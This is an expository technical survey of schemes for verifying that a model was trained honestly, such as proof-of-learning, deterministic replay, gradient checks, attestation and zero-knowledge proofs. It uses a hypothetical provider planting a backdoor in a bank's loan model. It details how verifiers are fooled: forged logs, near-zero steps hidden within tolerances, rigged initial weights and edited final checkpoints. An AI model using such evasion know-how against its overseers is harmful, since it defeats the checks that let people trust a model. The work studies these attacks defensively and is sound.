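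The defender's main difficulty is getting labeled triggers. Kaneko tried generating them from the backdoored model with Piccolo, an existing tool. This worked when a trigger had to contain up to eight secret strings, though it took somewhat more data than correct labels would have required. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

Kaneko's theorem requires the initialization and all other random choices to be independent of the trigger rule, so it doesn't cover Snoogle's rigged weights. The bank could still approximate the Fourier key from examples if it had many triggered applications from customers who otherwise resembled its usual applicants. The difference between the average triggered application and the average ordinary one would be close to the key. However, the bank would first need to know which applications were triggered, and it can't learn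 this from the training algorithm.

ARC suggests a version of the game in which the defender also sees the attacker's computation. This version is motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while it appears to be in training. Developers who worry about this can observe the whole training process. In Snoogle's case, seeing the computation would expose the backdoor only if it included the step where Snoogle picks the key and draws the weights to match.

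## Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

The bank would be better off if it had a record of Snoogle's computation. In proof-of-learning, the prover logs the training run, and the verifier later repeats parts of it to check that they lead to the logged weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed the scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle who owns a model. If a thief copies Snoogle's loan model and claims to have trained it, Snoogle can show the log of its run, while the thief has only the final weights. They also meant the scheme for companies that spread training over untrusted workers and want to check that each did its share.

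### What the prover logs

The log contains:

- the weights after every $k$ steps, beginning with the initial weights;
- the examples in every batch, in order;
- a hash of each batch;
- the settings at every step, such as the optimizer and the step size.

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief therefore cannot copy the log or claim to have published it first. If the training data are private, the prover hands over only the batches that the verifier asks for, and the hashes prevent the prover from swapping them. The training itself doesn't change.

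The verifier also has to check the initial weights. Otherwise the thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. If a run starts from an existing model, Jia and colleagues require a proof-of-learning for that model too. If it starts from random weights, the verifier tests whether each layer's weights look like a sample from the declared distribution.

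### The acceptance rule

The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. In every epoch it picks the $Q$ stretches with the largest movement. For each of these it loads the checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps with the logged batches and settings, and arrives at weights $W'_{t+k}$. It accepts the log if every repeated stretch satisfies

$$d(W'_{t+k},\, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

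where $d$ is a measure of distance, such as ordinary Euclidean distance. The tolerance $\delta$ has to exceed the largest error in an honest re-run, because rounding differs between chips and even between runs on the same chip. It also has to be well below $d_{\text{ref}}$, the typical distance between two models from independent training runs.

Suppose a model has two weights. Independent runs end up about 2 apart, re-runs of honest training land within 0.005 of the logged weights, and the verifier sets $\delta = 0.01$. In the log, one stretch takes the weights from $(0.50, -0.20)$ to $(0.62, -0.29)$, a distance of 0.15. The verifier's re-run ends at $(0.621, -0.288)$, about 0.002 from the logged weights, so the stretch passes. If Snoogle had secretly trained on other batches, a re-run with the declared ones might end at $(0.58, -0.31)$, about 0.045 from the logged weights, and the verifier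 would reject the log.

Checking the largest steps is a good way to catch a splice, in which a thief briefly trains a fresh model from random weights, then switches to the stolen model and trains that a little further. Every step in such a log is genuine except the jump between the two models. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, the jump was about as long as $d_{\text{ref}}$ and far longer than any real step, so checking the largest step in each epoch exposed it. With 390 steps per epoch, checking one random step per epoch would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

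### What checking costs

Jia and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and a larger one, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Each run lasted 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.1% of $d_{\text{ref}}$. Repeating the whole run with the same initial weights and batches gave an error of 96%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Using deterministic operations reduced this to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Deterministic operations didn't reduce the error for ResNet-50.

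The verifier therefore has to work in short stretches, which means storing many checkpoints. For ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, the trade-off looks like this if the verifier repeats one stretch per epoch:

| Checkpoint after every | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% |
| 100 steps | 780 | 0.84 GB | 26% |
| Epoch (390 steps) | 200 | 0.22 GB | 100% |

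Storing the weights at half precision halves the space they take up. Jia and colleagues favor roughly one checkpoint per epoch, because many developers save those anyway. But the stretch of training between checkpoints is then a whole epoch, so a verifier who checks one stretch per epoch has to repeat the entire run.

Longer stretches between checkpoints also require a looser tolerance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, repeated the experiments with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Honest re-runs were off by 3% of $d_{\text{ref}}$ on CIFAR-10 and by 33% on CIFAR-100. To accept the honest CIFAR-100 re-runs, a verifier would have to tolerate errors of a third of the distance between unrelated models, which leaves a lot of room for cheating.

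### Spoofs that hide in the tolerance

Jia and colleagues count a spoof as a successful attack only if it takes less computation than honest training, because a thief who uses as much as the owner did gains nothing from the theft. They could not prove that such a spoof is impossible. Their main argument was a conjecture that a thief who works backwards from the final weights needs at least as much computation per step as training does. In their experiments, working backwards took about ten times as much.

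Zhang and colleagues showed that a thief doesn't have to work backwards. They first tried, without success, to alter a batch of images so that a single training step would jump from a barely trained model to the stolen one. After about as much computing time as honest training, the error on CIFAR-10 was 28% of $d_{\text{ref}}$, compared with 3% for an honest log.

Their later attacks exploit the tolerance instead. The thief invents checkpoints that are less than $\delta$ apart and imperceptibly alters the training images so that training on them hardly moves the weights. The verifier's re-run then stays close enough to its starting point to pass when compared with the next invented checkpoint. The table shows how many steps a fake log could have while still passing and taking less time to produce than an honest one.

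| Data | Honest steps | Basic version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Both versions also worked on CIFAR-10 when the thief had only images of the same kind as the owner's training images and none of the training images themselves. They still took less time than training, even when the thief used a much slower chip than the owner.

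Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included the original designers, agreed that the scheme was broken but thought the problem was worse than this attack showed. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, they pointed out that Zhang and colleagues had let the attacker choose the distance between checkpoints, which is the verifier's decision. The attack stopped working on CIFAR-100 when Fang and colleagues made both that distance and the tolerance ten times smaller.

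Their own attack works at any setting and requires no training. The thief again invents closely spaced checkpoints, but declares a step size of almost zero. In the two-weight example, a false stretch might go from $(0.50, -0.20)$ to $(0.503, -0.204)$. The verifier's re-run stays at $(0.50, -0.20)$, 0.005 from the logged weights and within the tolerance of 0.01. About 400 such stretches cover the distance of 2 between unrelated models.

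Fang and colleagues tested this with a tolerance of 0.8% of $d_{\text{ref}}$ and a verifier that repeated every stretch, and the spoofs passed on both datasets. Making each false stretch takes at most as much computation as running the network forwards on one batch. An honest training step takes about three times that, so with 100 steps between checkpoints the spoof needs less than 0.4% of the computation of honest training.

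The verifier repeats the run with whatever settings the prover declared. *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* (cleverhans, 2022) notes that the protocol cannot check that those settings are correct. This is a serious flaw for a court judging between two strangers, but it matters less to the bank, which can fix the step size in the agreed procedure. The attack with altered images would also fail if the bank supplied the data itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who knows the dataset beforehand can easily stop their attack.

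### Steering the verifier's choice

A verifier that checks only the largest movements assumes that if those are genuine, the rest of the log is too. Jia and colleagues recognized that a thief who knows $Q$ could defeat this method by taking $Q$ real training steps in each epoch with a huge step size, because the verifier would then check only those steps.

Fang and colleagues carried out this attack with $Q = 5$, and the verifier picked the five genuine stretches every time. If a checkpoint is saved after every step, the thief would really train for only 5 of the 390 steps in an epoch. A verifier who repeats more than five stretches per epoch also checks false ones, but the thief can adapt if they know the new number.

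Random selection would stop the thief from controlling which stretches are checked, if the verifier draws them only after the prover has committed to the log. In this example, a single random draw would pick a false stretch almost 99% of the time. But the verifier detects the fraud only if that stretch fails the re-run, and with a fixed tolerance it may well pass. Random selection is also poor at finding a splice, so the verifier still needs to check the largest movements.

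### Why a security proof needs better learning theory

Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure by showing that an attacker would have to solve a well-studied hard problem to break it. Fang and colleagues explain why nobody can yet do this for proof-of-learning. They prove that a smallest possible tolerance exists at each step for any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept. But calculating that tolerance would require an accurate model of how hardware and software noise affects training, and there isn't one. A verifier who repeats only some stretches of a run would also need to know which steps to check to establish that the others are valid. Researchers who study optimizers have worked on similar questions without settling them.

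The hardest gap is that nobody knows whether a thief who has the final weights can use them to find another genuine training path to those weights with less computation. Some simple models have a single best solution, so anyone who trains one to the end arrives at the same weights, and a log of that training is genuine whoever made it. Deep networks have many good solutions. When Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, changing only the initial weights and the data order, the final weights were about 71 apart, although each set had a length of only about 55. A thief is therefore very unlikely to reach the stolen weights by ordinary training.

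Fang and colleagues looked for a training path from a different initialization to the stolen weights and didn't find one. They tried every training image in turn, and none produced a step towards the stolen weights, whether the network was fresh or had been trained for 200 epochs. Generating artificial training data didn't work either, because reducing the distance to the stolen model tended to increase the ordinary training error. A specially designed optimizer got steadily closer but was still far away after 200 epochs. They believe no efficient method currently exists for deep networks, and they expect that finding one would take progress in learning theory.

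### Repairs up to 2025

The simplest repair makes the tolerance depend on how far the weights moved. If $g$ is the movement in the log and $g'$ the movement in the re-run, Fang and colleagues propose accepting a stretch only if

$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

with $\alpha = 1$. In the two-weight example, the honest stretch moves by 0.15 and has an error of 0.002, so it passes easily. In the false one, the re-run hardly moves at all, so the permitted error is almost zero and the stretch fails. In their tests, this rule caught both their own near-zero steps and the attack by Zhang and colleagues. It also accepted five honest runs with a step size 100 times smaller than usual. It can't help with stretches that the verifier never repeats, though, and nobody has proved that a cleverer spoof wouldn't pass.

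*PoLO* (2025) combines proof-of-learning with a chain of watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model's owner. Verification takes 1.5–10% of the resources that traditional methods need, and forging a proof takes 1.1 to 4 times as many resources as producing an honest one.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (August 2025) that the weakness in schemes based on re-running training had still not been fixed. They also broke a scheme that, instead of repeating training, checks the sequence of checkpoints for statistical signs of honest training. On CIFAR-10, an honest log and a forged one scored the same on five of the scheme's six measures, and the honest log looked more suspicious on the sixth.

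Their own scheme compares the logs of rival claimants. For each log, the verifier creates a small set of artificial images that would push a network along the logged training path. The verifier then trains new networks on these images and measures their accuracy on real ones. The claimant whose images give the highest accuracy wins, because a genuine path should contain more information about the real training data than a forged one.

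Chang and colleagues tested this on six combinations of network and dataset, with seven forged logs for each. With the largest artificial sets (500 or 1,000 images), the honest log's accuracy was 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With smaller sets, at least one forgery had higher accuracy than the honest log in six of ten settings. A ratio of 1.07 is a thin margin, and an attacker who knows the scheme could try to forge logs that score well on it.

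### A prover who really trained the model

These attacks and repairs are about a thief with little information and a limited budget. Snoogle, by contrast, ran the training, has every intermediate checkpoint and chose the random numbers. A backdoor in a bank's loan model could also be worth far more than the computing time, so Snoogle might gladly pay for several training runs to produce one convincing log. The cost of forging a *PoLO* proof would discourage a thief but probably not Snoogle. The analysis by Chang and colleagues likewise assumes that the forger spends less than the honest trainer. Their verifier also picks the best of several logs, so it would pick Snoogle's if there were no others.

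With rigged initial weights, Snoogle doesn't need to forge anything, since an accurate log of the run will pass. It would have to forge the log if it trained on undeclared data. In the log, it would want to replace the batches containing this data with batches without it that move the weights in nearly the same way, much as Shumailov and colleagues imitated poisoned batches with clean ones. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) did something similar in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* to show that a model's owner can deny having used a particular person's data. Starting from a real run, they produced false logs that left out one chosen training example. This worked for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

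It is much less clear that Snoogle could hide poisoned examples this way. Kong and colleagues removed one example per log, while a poisoner usually needs many. They also could not produce valid logs that left out examples very different from the rest of the data, and an application with a trigger and a false label may well be such an example. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2025) call for reassessing how strong existing forging attacks are.

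Timestamps are less useful here than in an ownership dispute, where the owner only has to publish before the thief. Snoogle could train in secret, prepare a false log, then commit to the "planned" data and pretend to begin. To rule this out, the bank would have to choose something that affects the run, such as the seed, after Snoogle has committed to the data. It could instead look for traces of the declared data in the checkpoints, as memorization tests do.

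The tolerance is also more useful to Snoogle than to a thief. The verifier restarts from a logged checkpoint for each stretch, so errors don't carry over from one stretch to the next, and Snoogle can add a small push to every stretch. With 780 stretches and a tolerance of 0.8% of $d_{\text{ref}}$, the pushes could add up to about six times the distance between unrelated models, though later training would undo some of this. The movable tolerance also leaves room for pushes, since with $\alpha = 1$ it allows a movement that points up to 60 degrees away from the honest one. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested whether Snoogle could plant a backdoor while staying within these tolerances. Later replay systems try to remove the hardware noise so that the verifier can require an exact match.

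### What a test of the initial weights can find

Jia and colleagues check random initial weights with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the values in a layer with the distribution they supposedly came from. For every number $x$, it takes the fraction of the layer's $n$ weights that are at most $x$, written $F_n(x)$, and the fraction $F(x)$ that the declared distribution predicts. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

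$$D = \max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)|$$

At the 1% significance level, the verifier rejects a large layer if $D$ exceeds about $1.63/\sqrt n$. For a layer with 256 rows and 784 columns, this limit is 0.0036. For instance, the layer would fail if 50.5% of its weights were negative when the distribution predicts 50%.

The test is good at detecting weights that have already had some training. On CIFAR-10, at least one layer failed the test after an average of seven training steps, when the network's accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-100, one step was enough. A thief therefore can't pass off a stolen model, or even a barely trained one, as a fresh initialization.

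Testing layers separately also produces false alarms. If the verifier tests 20 layers at the 1% level, an honestly trained network fails at least one test about 18% of the time. The verifier can correct for this with a stricter level per layer, but that makes each test less sensitive.

The test doesn't check where each value sits in the layer, and Zhang and colleagues exploited this. Their attack is easier if the initial weights are close to the stolen ones, so they drew honest random values and arranged them in the same order of size as the stolen model's weights. The values are still a genuine sample, so they should pass the test. The sabotage by Grosse and colleagues, which rearranged honest weights to switch neurons off, would pass for the same reason. A verifier could detect Zhang and colleagues' arrangement by comparing the order of the initial weights with that of the final ones.

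Better tests of this kind don't reliably detect planted weights drawn to look Gaussian. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, each weight in a 256 by 784 matrix is still normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 0.9994 instead of 1. This shifts the predicted fractions by at most about 0.00015, less than a twentieth of the test's limit, so the matrix would pass almost exactly as often as an honestly drawn one. Even the sum-of-squares test described earlier is right only about 58% of the time for one such matrix.

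The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't detect the 2022 Fourier backdoor either, because it is efficient and no efficient test can detect the backdoor if the lattice assumption holds. Snoogle can also run the test privately before training starts and, if a draw fails by chance, draw again with almost no extra work.

Chang and colleagues still rely on statistical tests to detect forged starting weights. This is reasonable if the forger is a thief trying to disguise a trained model, but it gives the bank little protection against weights that Snoogle planted.

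## Replaying parts of a training run despite hardware noise

If the bank repeats an honest training run on a different type of chip, it gets slightly different weights, even with the same code, data and seed. The 2021 proof-of-learning scheme therefore accepts differences within a tolerance, and Snoogle can hide small changes inside it. Newer schemes leave Snoogle much less room to cheat during the run, but most of them don't check the starting weights, so they would accept a run that began from rigged ones.

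### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers store a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

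Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in two different orders gives totals a few millionths apart, which round to 23.390625 and 23.375 in 16 bits.

The graphics processors (GPUs) used for training split each long sum among thousands of parallel threads. The split depends on core count, cache size and memory delays, so different GPU models add the same numbers in different orders. Special software can keep the order constant, but *DiFR* (2025) notes that this gives identical results only while the hardware and software stay the same. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights whenever they repeated a run on the same type of GPU, but different weights when they changed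 the type.

Even with the same seed, different GPUs can generate different random numbers. In a test using PyTorch, a common training library, five types of GPU generated the same numbers from one seed in lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but some generated different values in longer lists. A verifier with the right seed may therefore still replay the wrong run unless the trainer and verifier also agree on how to generate the numbers.

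The differences in the weights are small compared with those from other sources of variation. Models trained on different GPUs ended up about 1.1 apart on average, while models that saw the data in a different order were about 133 apart. But a fixed tolerance is hard to choose because the differences are uneven. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that most steps produce tiny mismatches, while a few produce mismatches ten times larger. A tolerance tight enough for the typical step makes honest runs fail on the rare large mismatches, while one loose enough to allow those gives a cheat extra room on every step.

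### Recording which way each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove the noise completely. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs and rounds after every layer. Noise affects only the last few digits, so rounding usually erases it. In the experiments, the GPUs calculated in 64 bits and rounded to 32.

Rounding fails to remove hardware noise when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's GPU might compute 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor's computes 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The two runs then diverge. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

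The trainer must not log a rounding direction for values that are close to a whole number. If its GPU computed 2.0001 and it logged "down", an auditor whose GPU computed 1.9999 would round down to 1, although both should get 2. The trainer uses a threshold to decide which values need an entry.

Now the auditor can repeat the run and get exactly the same weights, so the two sides can compare hashes and require an exact match. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, where every node is a hash of the two nodes below it. The single hash at the top then commits to all the checkpoints. If the top hashes differ, the two sides trace down the tree to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then repeat only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one to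 see who is right.

The method gave exact matches between all pairs of three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). The team trained ResNet-50, a 23-million-weight image network, from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, a 117-million-weight language model, on Shakespeare. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is the main overhead. After compression, the rounding log takes up about 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2, so the 100-epoch ResNet-50 run would produce about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor makes only 20 to 25 corrections per step and uses almost none of the log, but nobody can yet predict which entries it will need. Rounding more coarsely made all corrections unnecessary in these experiments, though it also slowed training.

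A dishonest trainer could manipulate the log. If Snoogle knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can find $n$ values near a rounding boundary and choose among the $2^n$ models that the different rounding decisions produce. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this cannot plant an arbitrary backdoor, because all of these models come from the correct data and settings and differ very little. The argument is plausible, but they leave a full analysis to future work. The auditor should check that its own value is near a boundary before it copies a rounding direction from the log. The published correction rule has no such check, so a false entry could move almost any value by one unit in its last digit.

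*Hawkeye* (2026) may eventually make the log unnecessary. It imitates the arithmetic of a particular NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor and has exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Using it requires knowing only which GPU did the original work. So far it covers matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, but not a complete run.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

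In OVIG, a scheme by Su and colleagues, the verifier keeps a tolerance but applies it to gradients. A model owner publishes the starting model, data, settings, seeds and batch order. The provider trains the model, saves a checkpoint every $s$ steps and commits to all the checkpoints on a blockchain. A committee then repeats some randomly chosen stretches of training between checkpoints.

At the end of a stretch, the committee has its own weights and the ones the provider logged. It computes the gradient at both sets of weights on the same batch, subtracts one gradient from the other and sorts the differences by size. The differences have to stay below a limit at each of 23 percentiles, in both absolute and relative terms. This catches a large change to a few weights, which might hardly affect an overall distance. The limits are three times the differences measured beforehand in honest training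 runs on several types of GPU.

If the logged weights differ from the replayed ones by a small amount $\delta$, the gradients differ by about

$$\nabla L(W+\delta) - \nabla L(W) \approx H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the error curves in each direction. The test is therefore strict about changes that matter for the training task and lenient about changes that don't.

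The scheme makes six trust assumptions:

- the provider cannot alter its commitments;
- it cannot predict which stretches the draw will pick;
- most committee members are honest;
- whoever set the limits did so honestly;
- the provider keeps the checkpoints and data available;
- everyone acts in their own financial interest.

Honest training rarely fails the check. With limits set from the first 100 steps and no safety factor, at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps failed. When the team added a safety factor of three and applied the limits to runs with different data, settings or GPUs, an average of 0.055% of honest stretches failed. The worst rate was 1.1%, when limits set on a mathematics dataset were applied to a dataset of general instructions. A provider loses its payment if a single stretch fails, so if each of 25 sampled stretches failed 1.1% of the time, about 24% of honest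 providers would go unpaid. A new dataset therefore probably needs new limits.

The test rejected every instance of four kinds of cheating: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing at lower precision without declaring it, and altering the input data. The differences were typically 700 to 2 million times the limit.

Su and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the attacker knows the limits and adds the largest change they allow. The attacker tried to flip 100 predictions per model, which the researchers chose because they were already close to flipping. The table shows the percentage the attacker flipped when the verifier compares gradients and when it compares weights by ordinary distance, as in proof-of-learning.

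| Verifier's test | 1 step between checkpoints | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, BERT | 2% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Distance between weights, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| Distance between weights, ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradients, all three models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gradient test can therefore use long stretches, which require fewer saved checkpoints. For a million-step run that trains 24.9 million weights of the language model Qwen3-4B, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps reduces storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. A five-member committee that checks 5% of the stretches adds 14.3% to the computation, not counting the work of setting the limits.

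It is less clear whether the test would stop a backdoor. Su and colleagues claim only that it detects deviations that noticeably change the gradient. Weights that matter only for triggered inputs, such as those of the signature check, have no gradient on ordinary batches. In principle, Snoogle could pass the test with a large change to the weights in directions where $H\delta$ is close to zero. Whether it could hide a useful backdoor this way is unknown, because the attacker in the experiments tried to flip predictions on ordinary inputs.

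The financial deterrent is also weaker against backdoors. The provider pays a deposit, which it can lose if it fails the audit. Su and colleagues calculate that $493 is enough for their example. But if a backdoor affects a single stretch and is worth $1 million to Snoogle, their formula would require a deposit of about $21 million at a 5% audit rate.

*TAO* (2025) also makes the tolerance finer, by setting a separate limit for each operation in a network. In a dispute, the parties narrow their disagreement down to one operation, which takes little computation to check.

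### Signing every update

Liu and Sharma largely avoid the noise problem because their system repeats selected updates on the trainer's own machine, right after the trainer performs them. The attestation program signs the record of each update and uses a hash of that record to decide whether to repeat the update, so Snoogle has to commit to its result before it learns whether the update will be repeated. The bank can check the finished chain of records without repeating any training.

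Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program hashes a much smaller sketch of them. It multiplies each row of a weight matrix by $l$ fixed random directions and keeps only the results. For a row of two weights and the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, changing one weight always changes the sketch, but raising the first by 0.8 and lowering the second by 0.6 leaves it the same, because $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. A change that leaves the sketch intact has to alter at least $l+1$ weights in the same row, so when the program repeats an update, it also compares one randomly chosen weight directly.

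Liu and Sharma prove that if the program repeats each update with probability $p$, a chain with $k$ invalid updates passes with probability at most about $(1-p)^k$, as long as the invalid updates show up in the sketch or the optimizer state. Training on undeclared data would normally show up there.

The limit is far weaker for direct edits that hide from the sketch. In that case the chance of missing one update is at most

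$$1 - p\,\frac{G}{|\Theta|}$$

where $G$ is the smallest number of weights such an edit has to change and $|\Theta|$ is the total number of weights. Suppose the model has two billion weights, the sketch uses 100 directions and Snoogle edits a single row. With $p = 1\%$, the program is guaranteed to notice an edit only about once in two billion times. Real edits may be much easier to catch. Liu and Sharma tried to build a harmful one for a model with 100 million weights, and the sketch exposed all the attempts they plot. That is encouraging evidence from one model, but the theorem itself gives almost no protection here.

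The system slowed the training of the two-billion-weight model by up to 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. These figures are for a version that runs an obfuscated attestation program on the trainer's computer. Its security depends on the engineering assumption that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract its code or modify it. Liu and Sharma's formal proof instead assumes a cryptographically secure link, such as a virtual machine that proves it ran a program correctly. They replaced this link to make the system faster.

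For the bank, this is the weakest part of the scheme. Snoogle owns the machine and can study the program for as long as it likes. If it extracted the signing keys, it could sign a record of training that never happened. As a test, Liu and Sharma asked an AI agent to forge a valid record, and the agent failed after eight hours. They don't claim that the obfuscation is fully secure, and a determined company could spend far longer on it.

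### Comparing several cloud providers

A bank that cannot repeat any training itself could hire several providers and compare their work. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. One provider does the whole run, and the client occasionally has others repeat part of it.

The providers may use different random seeds, so their weights won't match. A malicious provider can also keep its weights close to those of honest providers by taking smaller training steps. The client therefore compares how the models behave. It covers parts of some reference images and measures how each model's answers change. The answers of honestly trained models change in similar ways, so the distances between these models form a tight cluster, and the client rejects any provider whose model falls outside it.

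The experiments used eight honest and eight malicious providers, each malicious one with its own backdoor. Over 15 runs, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly and wrongly rejected one honest provider. Jia and colleagues also tried to train backdoored models that imitate honest ones on the reference images, but these still fell outside the cluster.

The attacker in Su and colleagues' experiments had more success. Against a version of this test with seven providers, it flipped 64% of the chosen predictions without leaving the cluster. The method is therefore good at finding standard backdoors, which change a model's behavior in many places, but much less reliable against a few targeted changes. It also assumes that malicious providers don't cooperate, and it needed about six honest providers to exceed 95% accuracy with the standard statistical test. The behavior measure works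 only for classifiers, so language generation would require a different one.

Replication takes a lot of computation for how little of the run it checks. In a 90,000-step run, having seven providers train five stretches of 2,000 steps each adds 60,000 steps, two-thirds as many as the original training. A single tampered step has only an 11% chance of falling into one of those stretches.

### How many tampered steps sampling catches

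The auditor in the rounding scheme repeats every step, so even one tampered step changes the later hashes and exposes the trainer. The other schemes rely on samples. Suppose a verifier repeats each step with probability $p$, and a tampered step always fails when repeated. The verifier misses one tampered step with probability $1-p$ and misses all $k$ of them with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of catching the trainer is

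$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Tampered steps | 1% repeated | 5% repeated | 10% repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Sampling works very well against a provider that cheats to save money. A provider that skips 1% of a million steps tampers with 10,000 of them, and a verifier that repeats even a random 1% of the steps would almost certainly find one. But to catch a single tampered step with 95% probability, the verifier has to repeat 95% of the run.

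The odds of catching the trainer depend on how many stretches contain tampering, so tampered steps in the same stretch count only once. In the example by Su and colleagues, 2,000 tampered steps in a row could fit into one of the 500 stretches, and an audit of 25 stretches would miss them 95% of the time. If the trainer tampered with ten stretches, the audit would still miss all ten about 60% of the time.

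A single tampered step does little harm if it is an ordinary gradient step on poisoned data, since later honest training tends to erase its effect. Jia and colleagues rely partly on this. They also assume that the provider doesn't know when the run will end, so it can't save its attack for the last stretch. But a provider can falsify a step without using gradients. Snoogle could finish the run honestly and then write edited weights into the final checkpoint, as in the Sparse Backdoor attack, and no later training would weaken them. A verifier who can replay only a few stretches of the run should therefore always include the last one.

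### Where the starting weights and seeds come from

All these checks concern what happens after the first weights exist. The table shows who provides the starting point in each scheme.

| Scheme | Starting weights | Seeds and data order | Would a tampered start pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Both sides generate them from a shared seed, or load an existing model | The trainer discloses them to the auditor | Not if the weights must come from the seed; yes for an existing model |
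| Su and colleagues | The model owner publishes them | The model owner publishes them | Yes, if the published model contains the backdoor |
| Liu and Sharma | The verifier has a copy | The trainer's choices go into the record | Yes, if the verifier accepts the copy |
| Jia and colleagues | The client chooses them | Each provider used its own seed in the tests | Yes |

Srivastava and colleagues mention undetectable backdoors as one reason to verify training. With an agreed public generator and a short seed, their scheme would expose a specially designed first layer, because the auditor would generate that layer independently and the hashes would differ from the first checkpoint onward. Snoogle could still try many seeds.

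In the scheme by Su and colleagues, the provider cannot substitute its own starting weights, because the first checkpoint has to match the published model. A backdoor already in that model would remain unless training happened to remove it.

Liu and Sharma make no claim about attacks through the initial state. They assume that the trainer can't hide much undeclared information there, since the verifier could see it by inspecting the weights. The 2022 and 2026 backdoors survive such inspection, which contradicts this assumption.

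The record in their system also shows which batches the trainer used, but not whether the trainer shuffled the data honestly. A trainer who chose clean batches to imitate poisoned ones would therefore pass, unless the bank counted how often each example appears.

Jia and colleagues gave honest providers a checkpoint that already contained a backdoor and asked them to continue the training. The providers passed the test about as easily as those who started from a clean checkpoint. They should have passed, because they had done nothing wrong, but their passing doesn't show the client whether the model contains a backdoor.

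## Cryptographic proofs that training was carried out correctly

A verifier who replays part of a training run has to see the data and the weights and repeat some of the work. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, Snoogle could instead send the bank a short file proving that it carried out every step of the run correctly. The bank could check the file quickly without seeing the data or the weights, but Snoogle would need far more computation to produce the proof than to train the model.

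### What the proof establishes

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, set out what such a proof should establish. One of their examples is a company that sells loan decisions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Snoogle publishes commitments to the dataset and to the finished model.
2. Both sides agree on a public description of the training, including the architecture, number of steps, batch size and step size.
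3. Snoogle produces a proof that it knows a dataset and a model matching the commitments, and that the described training turns one into the other.
4. The bank checks the proof against the commitments and the description.

An honest Snoogle can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means that if the claim is false, a cheating Snoogle with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of passing. Zero-knowledge means that the bank learns nothing except that the claim is true. A bank that supplied the data itself may not care about secrecy, but it still benefits from the quick check. It must also check that the model it receives matches the commitment, because otherwise Snoogle could prove that it trained one model correctly and deliver another.

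### One gradient step as equations

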